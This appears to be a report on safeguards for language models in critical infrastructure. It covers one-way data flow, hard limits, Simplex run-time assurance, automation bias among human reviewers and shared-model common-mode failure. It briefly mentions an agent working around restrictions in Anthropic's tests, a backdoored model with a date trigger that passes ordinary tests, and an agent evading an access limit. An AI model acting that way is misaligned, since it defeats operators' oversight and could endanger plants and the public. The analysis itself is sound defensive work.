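One-way data flow makes it much harder for a model that is only meant to give advice to control equipment. The operational technology (OT) network sends copies of its readings to a separate computer where the model runs, and accepts no connections from it. CISA prefers this arrangement because the AI system then gives attackers no permanent path into the plant. An agent that works around restrictions, as Claude did in Anthropic's tests, would have no route to the machinery. One-way flow doesn't stop people from acting on bad advice, such as when engineers follow a faulty maintenance schedule. It also rules out any use in which the model adjusts the process itself.

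For those uses, engineers can set hard limits. Software might reject any reactor temperature the model chooses outside the range of 60 to 80°C, and any change faster than 1°C a minute. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) applies such limits to a model that tunes the controller of a machine that moves material between rolls. Every change must pass a simulation before it reaches the hardware. One limit restricts how fast the control signal can change, because an abrupt change in torque could damage the motors.

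Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, explain mathematically why such limits help. In their scheme, an ordinary controller adjusts the process many times a second, and the language model changes only the controller's settings, every few seconds or minutes. If a setting is wrong by δ, and the controller's output moves by at most L for each unit of change in the setting, the output is wrong by at most L × |δ|. Suppose the ideal temperature setting is 70°C and the controller moves a steam valve by at most 2 percentage points per degree. The limits of 60 and 80°C keep δ within 10 degrees, so the valve is never more than 20 points from where it should be, whatever the model writes. Du and Chan assume only that large errors are improbable, whereas a hard limit rules them out. They call their stability argument a design template, not a theorem, and name the lack of formal stability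 proofs as the field's central open problem.

A setting can be within its permitted limits and still be wrong for the plant's current condition. A temperature of 80°C, for example, may be safe with full cooling but dangerous when the cooling valve is stuck. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of checking a model's proposal. A symbolic check tests whether the named equipment exists and whether the plant's rules allow the step. It takes almost no computing time but can't detect when the plant is unable to reach a permitted temperature. A simulation check first tries the proposal on a digital copy of the plant. It is slower, and it would catch the stuck valve only if the copy includes that fault.

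### Equipment that can overrule the model

An independent safety system has its own sensor, logic and valve. The system cuts off the feed when pressure passes a fixed limit, whether a model, a person or a worn pump caused the rise. Independent hardware in the Therac-20 radiation therapy machine protected patients from a software error similar to one that later killed people treated with the Therac-25. Such a system covers only dangers that someone foresaw and could measure, so a pressure trip won't detect a contaminated batch. It also works only if the plant has a safe state to move to. A reactor can usually be shut down, but in the 2003 blackout each power line that shut down shifted its load onto others.

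The Simplex design, also called run-time assurance, keeps the process going. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems. It has three parts: a complex controller that performs well but has no safety guarantee, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. It works like this:

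1. The complex controller runs the process while the monitor watches its state.
2. If the process nears the edge of its safe range, the monitor switches to the simple controller.
3. The simple controller brings the process back to a stable state, probably with lower output.
4. The monitor can then return control to the complex controller, a step that *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) includes in its account of the design.

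The monitor must switch to the simple controller early enough to keep the plant within safe limits. Suppose a reactor must stay below 100°C, its temperature can rise by 2°C a minute, and the simple controller needs five minutes to stop the rise. The monitor must then switch before the reactor reaches 90°C. If deposits in the cooling pipes made the temperature rise by 3°C a minute, a switch at 90°C would let the reactor reach 105°C. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the engineers know the plant.

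Pairing a complex AI controller with a simple one is attractive because nobody has to verify the complex one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the complex controller's authority, so that it runs the process only while the safety conditions hold. *GURU* (2026) mentions uses of this design in flight control and spacecraft. A second copy of the same model would be a poor substitute for the simple controller because, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out, ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to design faults that the copies share. *GURU* reports the same concern in nuclear power, where the established defence is to use different designs.

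The Simplex design works best where a simple program can do the complex one's job safely, if less well, such as holding a temperature. It is of little use for a control-room assistant that mainly reads and writes text, because a simple program can't safely take over tasks like interpreting an ambiguous fault report.

### Language models in simulated plants

*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these protections in a simulation. When monitoring software detected a fault, language-model agents proposed a safer operating state and the settings or equipment needed to reach it. Other software tested the proposal on a digital copy of the plant and checked it against interlocks and operating limits. If the proposal failed, the agents received the reason and tried again. After a fixed number of failures, a conventional safety routine took over. An earlier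 framework, *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), similarly hands control to a cautious fixed policy or a person.

The study used two small OpenAI models that are now old, and ran each fault ten times per model:

| Simulated plant | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit | 60 of 60 runs | 51 of 60 runs |
| Stirred-tank reactor | 28 of 30 runs | 23 of 30 runs |

The researchers counted a reactor run as a failure if the safety routine had to take over, even though the plant might have kept running, so the scores understate how often the whole system coped. In the mixing unit, GPT-4o-mini never left out a needed pump or valve, but it sometimes switched on equipment it shouldn't have. With a degraded main pump, 71 of its 184 activations were wrong.

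A designer shouldn't count retries as independent layers of protection, because a model may keep failing in the same way. When a reactor's cooling valve stuck nearly closed, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all ten runs, typically after about two retries. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four, all without a retry. In the other runs, it kept making proposals that failed the same test. If each retry had had an independent 40% chance of success, five retries would have rescued 92% of those runs.

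These results provide little evidence about unfamiliar faults, because the digital copy can only test faults that engineers have modelled. They also depend on the assumption that the copy represents the plant well. A full recovery took 33 to 52 seconds on average, which is fast enough for slow processes but not for those that need a response in milliseconds.

### How well people catch a model's errors

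Human approval is the most common safeguard for language models and the easiest to add. The model writes a draft, and the software holds it until a person approves it. This stops errors that the reviewer recognises. The main threat to this safeguard is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review of aviation, medical and military research as finding that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when their mental workload is high.

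Most of the recent experiments are medical. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one of the starkest, by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. However, the AI was fictional, and its 30% error rate was artificially high.

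People trained to evaluate a model's output can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 14.0 percentage points lower than the others on diagnostic reasoning, after adjustment, and 18.3 points lower on naming the right diagnosis. If the whole difference came from the three cases with planted errors, the drop on those cases was about twice as large. Consulting the model was optional, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that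 about 70% of the doctors did so.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the reviewer's miss rate. In the study, 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone, then saw a model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a doctor had been right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time. Doctors kept it 34.8% of the time if they thought a cited source supported the wrong answer, and 92% of the time if they didn't. The last three percentages are rough because they come from only 48 decisions.

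Citations are a common remedy for invented answers, and CAISO's agents supply them. They make an answer easier to check, but a source that only looks relevant can make the reviewer less careful. Explanations have a similar weakness. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

Other results are more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Under a strict definition, its error misled the pathologist in 12 of those 120, or one in ten. This matches the rate in the first calculation above, though the definition probably leaves out cases that the pathologist would have got wrong anyway. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts gave up a correct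 judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. The 560 include assessments in which the advice was right, so 7% isn't the rate at which experts failed to catch wrong advice. Time pressure didn't change this figure but made the resulting errors worse. The experts used the AI's advice to correct their own mistakes in only 29 assessments, so in this experiment the advice reversed more correct judgements than wrong ones.

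The table puts Chanda and colleagues' miss rates into the chemical plant calculation, with ten dangerous errors a year and the same interlock.

| Share of errors the reviewer misses | Where the figure comes from | Errors reaching the interlock each year | Years between accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Chanda and colleagues: no source seems to support the error | 0.8 | 125 |
| 10% | Assumed careful reviewer | 1 | 100 |
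| 35% | Chanda and colleagues: all cases | 3.5 | 28 |
| 50% | Assumed tired or over-trusting reviewer | 5 | 20 |
| 65% | Chanda and colleagues: a source seems to support the error | 6.5 | 15 |

The assumption that a reviewer misses half is therefore well within the range researchers have measured. These doctors had worked out the right answer before they saw the model's, but a reviewer in a control room usually sees the draft first and so might do worse. Checking may also be harder there, since an engineer might need to simulate the grid to know whether a switching instruction is safe. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to corroborate. Running the simulation automatically and showing the result beside the draft would give the engineer evidence independent of the model.

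### Falling back to manual operation

When a model fails or its performance drops, staff can switch it off and work without it. CISA advises operators to decide in advance how bad the output must become before they return to conventional automation or manual control. This limits how long a failure lasts, but only if someone notices the error. Manual work also requires enough staff, and they may lose the necessary skills while the model does the work. The outage requests that CAISO receives each day take about 40 hours to review by hand, which is a day's work for five analysts. If a grid operator with the same workload had cut its team to two, it would fall another 24 hours of work behind each day the system was down.

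Many infrastructure companies couldn't operate manually for long. In *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (November 2026), the OT Cyber Coalition argues that the ability to keep operating through disruption should be a central aim of US policy on AI security. The IT Nerd (2026) reports in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* that the coalition cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. Hoffman, writing for SANS, reports from its 2025 survey that almost 20% of incidents in industrial control systems took more than a month to fix. In an older SANS survey, 56% of organisations had a documented and rehearsed plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident, so having a plan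 is evidently easier than sustaining that kind of operation.

The surveys had different samples and questions, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable. The percentages also overstate how hard it would be for a plant to cope with losing only its language model, because its conventional automation would still work. The 15% figure becomes more relevant as companies connect models more closely to that automation, since a fault could then force them to switch off both.

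### Safeguards that operators can't use

Some protections that work in research would fail in a working plant. Thapa and colleagues found that researchers often assume they can repeat experiments offline, inspect the model and its data, and control the test conditions. A water company can't stop the supply to run a test, and can rarely take equipment out of service. If it rents a model from a cloud provider, it can't use a safeguard that needs access to the model's internals. Old equipment may not produce data that a modern monitor can read. John Strand, a security consultant quoted by The IT Nerd, says that some systems have run for decades and can't be isolated from other networks without serious operational problems.

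Thapa and colleagues drew on 226 sources but don't estimate how many operators face each constraint. Their most useful suggestion is to judge a safeguard by the time from the start of unsafe behaviour to its containment, instead of by the accuracy of its detector. If software flags a bad action in one second, but staff need four minutes to confirm it, ten to get approval and one to act, containment takes about 15 minutes. Knight Capital's faulty server would have made 1.3 million trades in that time. An automatic stop would be much better in such a case, even if it sometimes halted good trades.

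### Where there is no interlock

Interlocks and Simplex both need a measurable quantity, a limit it mustn't pass and a safe state to return to. Clinical advice and credit decisions usually lack all three. No sensor detects that a discharge summary gives the wrong dose or that a bank has turned down a reliable borrower. The bank eventually learns which loans went bad, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. Stopping isn't safe either, because a patient may need the treatment and an applicant may need the loan.

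Some of the weaker patterns do transfer to banks and hospitals. A bank can cap the size of a loan that a model may recommend, or hold an unusual payment for a day so that someone can cancel it. A hospital can similarly cap doses, though a cap would miss the doubled dose in the earlier example.

Without an interlock, most of the protection comes from the reviewer. If a hospital's model makes ten dangerous errors a year and doctors miss 1 in 10, one patient a year is harmed. If they miss half, five are harmed. To match the chemical plant's one accident per 100 years, the doctors could miss only 1 error in 1,000, and nobody in the experiments came close to that. Adding a pharmacist who also missed 1 in 10 would reduce the harm to one patient every ten years, but only if the pharmacist's mistakes were independent of the doctors', which is unlikely when they all read the same plausible summary.

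## What happens when many operators depend on the same few models?

When many operators depend on one model, a single fault can stop or mislead all of them at once. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Even if the total number of failures stays the same, they can do far more harm when they happen together.

Imagine ten neighbouring grid companies that use the same control-room assistant. Three kinds of fault could reach all ten:

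- A storm leads all ten to ask much the same question, and the model misreads the same ambiguous rule each time.
- The developer's service goes down, or the developer withdraws the model.
- The developer installs a new version that has a defect, or that an attacker has tampered with.

An outage is obvious, and staff can go back to the manual, but a wrong answer or a bad update may do damage for weeks before anyone notices. Wrong answers affect many companies at once only if they ask similar questions at about the same time, whereas an outage or an update affects every customer whatever they ask.

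The companies may not know which components they share. Two companies could buy assistants from rival integrators without learning that both assistants run on the same model. Thapa and colleagues point out that sharing a code library, document collection or update channel creates the same exposure as sharing a model, and that tools for listing an AI product's components are still immature.

### The beta-factor model

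Reliability engineers often describe common-mode failure with the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each unit's failures comes from causes that make every unit fail at once, and the rest happen independently.

Suppose each of the ten companies has a 0.01 chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 100 billion billion. If β is 10%, the failures divide like this:

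- Shared causes: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, striking all ten companies
- Separate causes: 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 a year for each company

All ten companies now fail together about once in 1,000 years. Each company's chance of failure is still 0.01, so none could detect the change from its own records.

The expected number of failures hasn't changed either. It is 0.1 a year in both cases. Whether the expected loss changes depends on what a joint failure costs. If a separate failure costs $10 million and a joint failure costs *C*, then:

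- Independent failures: 10 × 0.01 × $10 million = $1 million a year
- With β at 10%: 10 × 0.009 × $10 million + 0.001 × *C* = $900,000 + 0.001 × *C*

If *C*, the cost of a joint failure, is $100 million, the same as ten separate failures, the second total is also $1 million. The expected loss rises only if *C* is more than $100 million. On a power grid it probably would be, because a company in trouble relies on its neighbours for power, repair crews and spare transformers, and in a joint failure the neighbours have none to lend. If *C* is $1 billion, the expected loss is $1.9 million a year. For a fault that one patch can fix everywhere, *C* could be below $100 million, and a joint failure would then cost less than ten separate ones.

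The model is crude, since a real shared fault might hit only four companies out of ten. The 10% is also an assumption, because estimating β takes a history of failures and evidence about AI is sparse. Of the 226 sources that Thapa and colleagues reviewed, only 23 dealt with how AI failures spread between systems.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Using different models protects companies from shared wrong answers only if the models err on different questions. Engineers once hoped that programs written by different people would fail on different inputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program, without communicating, to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) recounts that across a million test cases the programs failed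 together significantly more often than independence would predict. Most of the joint failures came from a few kinds of fault, particularly in the geometry.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using models from several companies and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs they requested, 48 passed the entry test. In a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many made the same mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They measured the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language or the agent did not eliminate the shared failures.

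Letting three programs vote still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and the average for the rest was about 173. Voting therefore worked well against errors unique to one program, but much less well against errors that several shared.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much of the benefit of voting among programs is lost when their failures are not independent. They had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, the vote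 achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

Different models also often make the same mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. This overlap was greater among more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. Joint errors may still become rarer as models improve, because better models make fewer errors overall.

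*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On these questions, a bank that followed the majority would have done worse than one that used only the best model.

Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Averaging three equally good forecasters reduces the typical error by only 8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.77, and by 32% if the correlation is 0.2.

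Some of this overlap may reflect misleading questions more than similar models. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any measure of excess agreement depends on what the researcher counts as independence. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for tempting wrong answers by comparing each pair of models with the other 36 in their study. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum possible overlap, the pairs with the most similar writing patterns scored 0.167 and the least similar scored 0.086. Choosing dissimilar models might roughly halve the excess overlap. But this method subtracts the mistakes that nearly every model makes, which are the most dangerous ones when ten grid companies face the same storm.

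### Lessons from hiring and lending

Researchers call shared reliance on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", after farms that plant a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that it can do harm even when nothing breaks. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person. A shared algorithm ranks candidates more accurately than either firm's own recruiters, so each firm does better by using it, whatever the other does. Yet both can end up with worse hires on average than if they had relied on their recruiters, because the firm that chooses second has to take the next candidate on the same list instead of drawing on an independent ranking. The result applies fairly well to banks competing for borrowers, but not to grid companies, because one company's correct switching instruction doesn't leave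 another company with a worse one.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied whether algorithms built from the same data or models produce more similar outcomes. They were concerned with people whom every firm rejects. Kim and colleagues later simulated 20 employers who each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants for the same job that the model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had chosen applicants at random, only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got none. That comparison exaggerates the harm, because some applicants were presumably unsuitable and good models should agree about them.

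Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that the number of people left without a job depends mainly on the number of jobs, not on how many algorithms the firms use. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in many. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise found no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it modelled. These are good arguments about hiring, but they depend on the fact that two firms can't hire the same person, so their choices have to differ. Infrastructure has no such limit, and ten grid companies can all follow the same bad advice. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future work because its structure differs from that of hiring.

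### Outages and the June 2026 withdrawal

Outages at AI developers usually last hours. On December 11, 2024, OpenAI's services, including ChatGPT and the interface that other companies' products use, were largely unavailable for more than four hours. OpenAI said new monitoring software had overloaded the systems that manage its servers. Control room staff could probably run operations manually for that long if enough of them were on duty.

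The withdrawal of two models in June 2026 lasted much longer, leaving customers without them for 19 days. On June 12, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most advanced models. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) explains that the order did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. According to the notice reproduced by Willison (2026), the department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

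Anthropic apologised for the disruption, but the harm to infrastructure was probably small. Customers could switch to its less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, which kept working. Fable 5 had also been on general release for only three days, so few companies could have come to depend on it. A utility that had spent a year building procedures around the model would have been worse off, because its engineers would have had to repeat their tests before relying on the replacement.

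Error rates and records of past outages could not have predicted this withdrawal, because the technology had not failed. An older model from the same developer worked as a backup this time, but it would not if an order covered the whole company. Operators outside the United States are more exposed. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. With these controls, a similar order might cut off every European customer on the same day while US utilities kept access.

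### How concentrated is the market?

A few developers supply most of the general-purpose models that businesses pay for. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. The estimate is a year old and covers businesses in general, so it is only a rough guide to spending by infrastructure operators. But if ten grid companies each picked one of these three developers, at least four would depend on the same developer.

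*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that the top three model suppliers accounted for 44% of the model suppliers firms named, and the top three cloud suppliers for 73% of the cloud suppliers. These figures cover all AI, including narrow models. They suggest that banks with different models may still share a cloud, so a shared cloud could be a more important common cause of outages than a shared model.

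In *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, listed among the main AI-related risks dependence on a few suppliers and the possibility that widely used models could lead firms to trade and lend in similar ways. The Bank of England warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that a common weakness in popular models could cause many firms to misjudge the same risk. Such an error might go unnoticed for years and then cause losses at all of those firms in the same recession. Neither body estimated how likely this is.

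Concentration also gives attackers a more valuable target. A report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, summarised in SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026), warns that one attack on the AI supply chain could affect several industries.

### AI depends on infrastructure too

In *Load-Bearing*, a December 2026 paper for the US think tank Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue that critical infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they are learning to manage its risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, which has exposed them to cyberattacks ever since. They also expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in when it fails. They therefore want safeguards now, before models are so deeply embedded that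 changing course becomes too expensive.

Their paper emphasises that infrastructure and AI models depend on each other. A grid company may need a model to manage its network, while the model needs telecoms lines and data centres, which in turn need power and water. A blackout could therefore cut off the model just when the control room is busiest. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) similarly warns that disruption at data centres could set off failures in other critical systems.

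An average availability figure doesn't show whether outages coincide with grid trouble. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. Suppose a grid company has ten hours of serious trouble a year. If the outages and the grid trouble are unrelated, they overlap for about 36 seconds a year on average. If grid trouble causes half of the downtime, they overlap for more than four hours. Backup generators at the data centre reduce the risk, but they don't keep the telecoms network running. A model on the company's own site, like the one behind eGridGPT's alarm dashboard, works without an outside connection.

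If a shared model led ten banks to block legitimate payments on the same afternoon, customers could not get around the problem by using another bank. Pendleton and colleagues contrast a bank, where an AI failure might cause an unneeded fraud alert, with a utility, where it might cut off power or water. That contrast is fair for one alert at one bank, but it understates the harm if many banks failed at once.

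### One well-tested model or several?

Operators benefit from sharing a model because they can pool their test results. If ten companies each mark 300 answers from a different model and find no errors, each can show that its model fails less than once in 100 questions. If they all test the same model on similar questions and find no errors, they can combine their 3,000 answers to show that it fails less than once in 1,000. They can also warn each other about errors, and one correction helps all of them.

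The beta-factor model provides a way to compare these benefits with the risk of joint failure. Suppose shared testing halves each company's chance of failure, to 0.005 a year, but half of the remaining failures affect all ten companies at once. With several models, each company's chance of failure stays at 0.01 a year, and β stays at 10% because different models still share some errors. A separate failure again costs $10 million.

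| Cost if all ten fail together | Expected loss per year, one shared model | Expected loss per year, several models |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $500,000 | $1 million |
| $1 billion | $2.75 million | $1.9 million |

The shared model is the better choice unless a joint failure costs more than about $433 million, which is over four times the cost of ten separate failures. This favours sharing a model for work such as summarising maintenance records, where one company's mistake has little effect on others, and using several models for switching advice on a connected grid. The numbers are invented, but a regulator could estimate the cost of a joint failure from past blackouts long before anyone has a reliable figure for β.

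Operators may be able to use several models without accepting worse ones. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that, for many tasks, equally accurate models can give conflicting predictions about individual cases. A second model helps most when the first has an outage or is withdrawn, provided the second comes from another developer and runs on a different cloud. It helps least against wrong answers, since the best models tend to give the same ones. Conventional grid-analysis software is a better check on those because it calculates power flows instead of predicting text, though it can still produce wrong results if it uses the same faulty data.

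The companies can keep the same model and guard against a defective update by agreeing to stagger their installations of each new version a week apart. This works only if the developer lets customers choose when to update, and only for defects that appear quickly. Thapa and colleagues note that a model with a hidden backdoor can pass ordinary tests if none of them contains the trigger. If an attacker sets the trigger to a date after the last company has updated, all ten will fail together.

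## What do developers' safety frameworks and usage policies cover?

The current safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't require the developer to act just because a grid company has started using its model, thousands of businesses depend on it, or it makes ordinary mistakes. The companies address particular uses mainly in their usage policies, which customers must accept to get access. Some of these policies mention power grids and hospitals, but they leave customers to judge the risk, and the developer can seldom check whether customers have done so.

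### What triggers the frameworks

The triggers below come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Developer | Risk areas that trigger action |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; sabotage by misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
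| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI that improves itself |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |

Anthropic comes closest to a deployment trigger, because its threshold for misaligned AI depends partly on how people use a model. The threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. But it concerns sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely, so it wouldn't cover a control-room model that misreads an ambiguous rule. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, and perhaps later in government and "other high-stakes settings". The research trigger mentions energy, but only as a field in which AI might speed up discoveries.

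OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A blackout caused by a wrong switching instruction is plausible and immediate, and engineers could measure the error rate behind it. It probably would not count as severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far more than the 2003 blackout cost. It also would not count as net new, which OpenAI defines as an outcome nobody could have caused with the tools of 2021, because large blackouts happened long before then. The framework would therefore miss a model that made such blackouts more frequent.

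OpenAI's framework does include infrastructure as a target, because a model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own might help someone hack industrial systems. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model neared the "Critical" level for cyberattack. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards.

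Google DeepMind considers a model acceptable to deploy if it reaches none of the company's capability levels, because such a model shouldn't have the abilities needed to contribute substantially to a severe harm. But a model doesn't need special abilities to make ordinary mistakes. Once a model reaches a level for misuse, the company may consider the scale of the deployment, since a small private one may be less risky than a large public one. A large number of users doesn't trigger an assessment by itself. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

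The companies left these gaps on purpose. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. Anthropic likewise points to its usage policy for risks that aren't catastrophic, so the gaps matter only if no other measure covers those risks.

### Would a regional blackout count under the law?

Legislators started from much the same list of dangers as companies' safety frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

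SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of "more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
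- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evaded the control of its developer or user

A blackout could easily be large enough, although much of its cost would be lost business, which may not count as loss of property. But a wrong switching instruction that an engineer approves fits none of the three kinds of conduct, so a blackout it caused wouldn't count, however many people died. An agent that got around an access limit and then tripped a line would be a harder case, because it might have evaded its user's control.

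New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's definition closely. The version the legislature passed in 2025 required 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. But it covered unsupervised conduct that would be a crime of recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it, which might have included a very careless error by an autonomous agent. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. Morrison Foerster reports that it will also require annual independent audits from 2028. Auditors who check whether a developer follows its framework may not notice a risk that the framework omits.

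The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to covering the blackout. Developers of models with systemic risk can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, such as major accidents and threats to critical infrastructure. The code lists a model's access to physical systems and its number of business users among the sources of risk. But the developer decides whether these other risks are systemic. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, and a developer could argue that an ordinary mistake doesn't meet that definition.

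Signatories must also report serious incidents, which under the Act include a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A developer might argue that a blackout is reversible once power returns, though any deaths would separately count as serious incidents. A developer could therefore have to report a blackout that it never had to consider beforehand.

Developers handle some of these legal duties outside their main frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices match the EU code and California's SB 53. Anthropic uses the plain meaning of "catastrophic risk" in its own policy and addresses SB 53's definition in separate documents.

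### Attacking infrastructure and operating it

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans anyone from using its models to help destroy or disrupt critical infrastructure, and gives power grids, water treatment plants and medical devices as examples. It doesn't exclude any industry from using them. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) introduced new controls on physical equipment, which took effect on November 12. They apply when hardware acts on a model's output without human approval and could injure someone, for instance by running an industrial process, a high-voltage circuit or an emergency shut-off. In these cases:

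- A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time.
- The equipment must stop or hold a safe state if that person intervenes or the connection to Anthropic drops.
- The equipment, or a controller independent of the model, must enforce any limits needed for safety, such as those on temperature, pressure or voltage.

These are sound engineering rules, and a chemical plant with its own pressure trip would already meet much of the third rule. A grid company might struggle to meet the second, since shutting down a power line isn't always safe.

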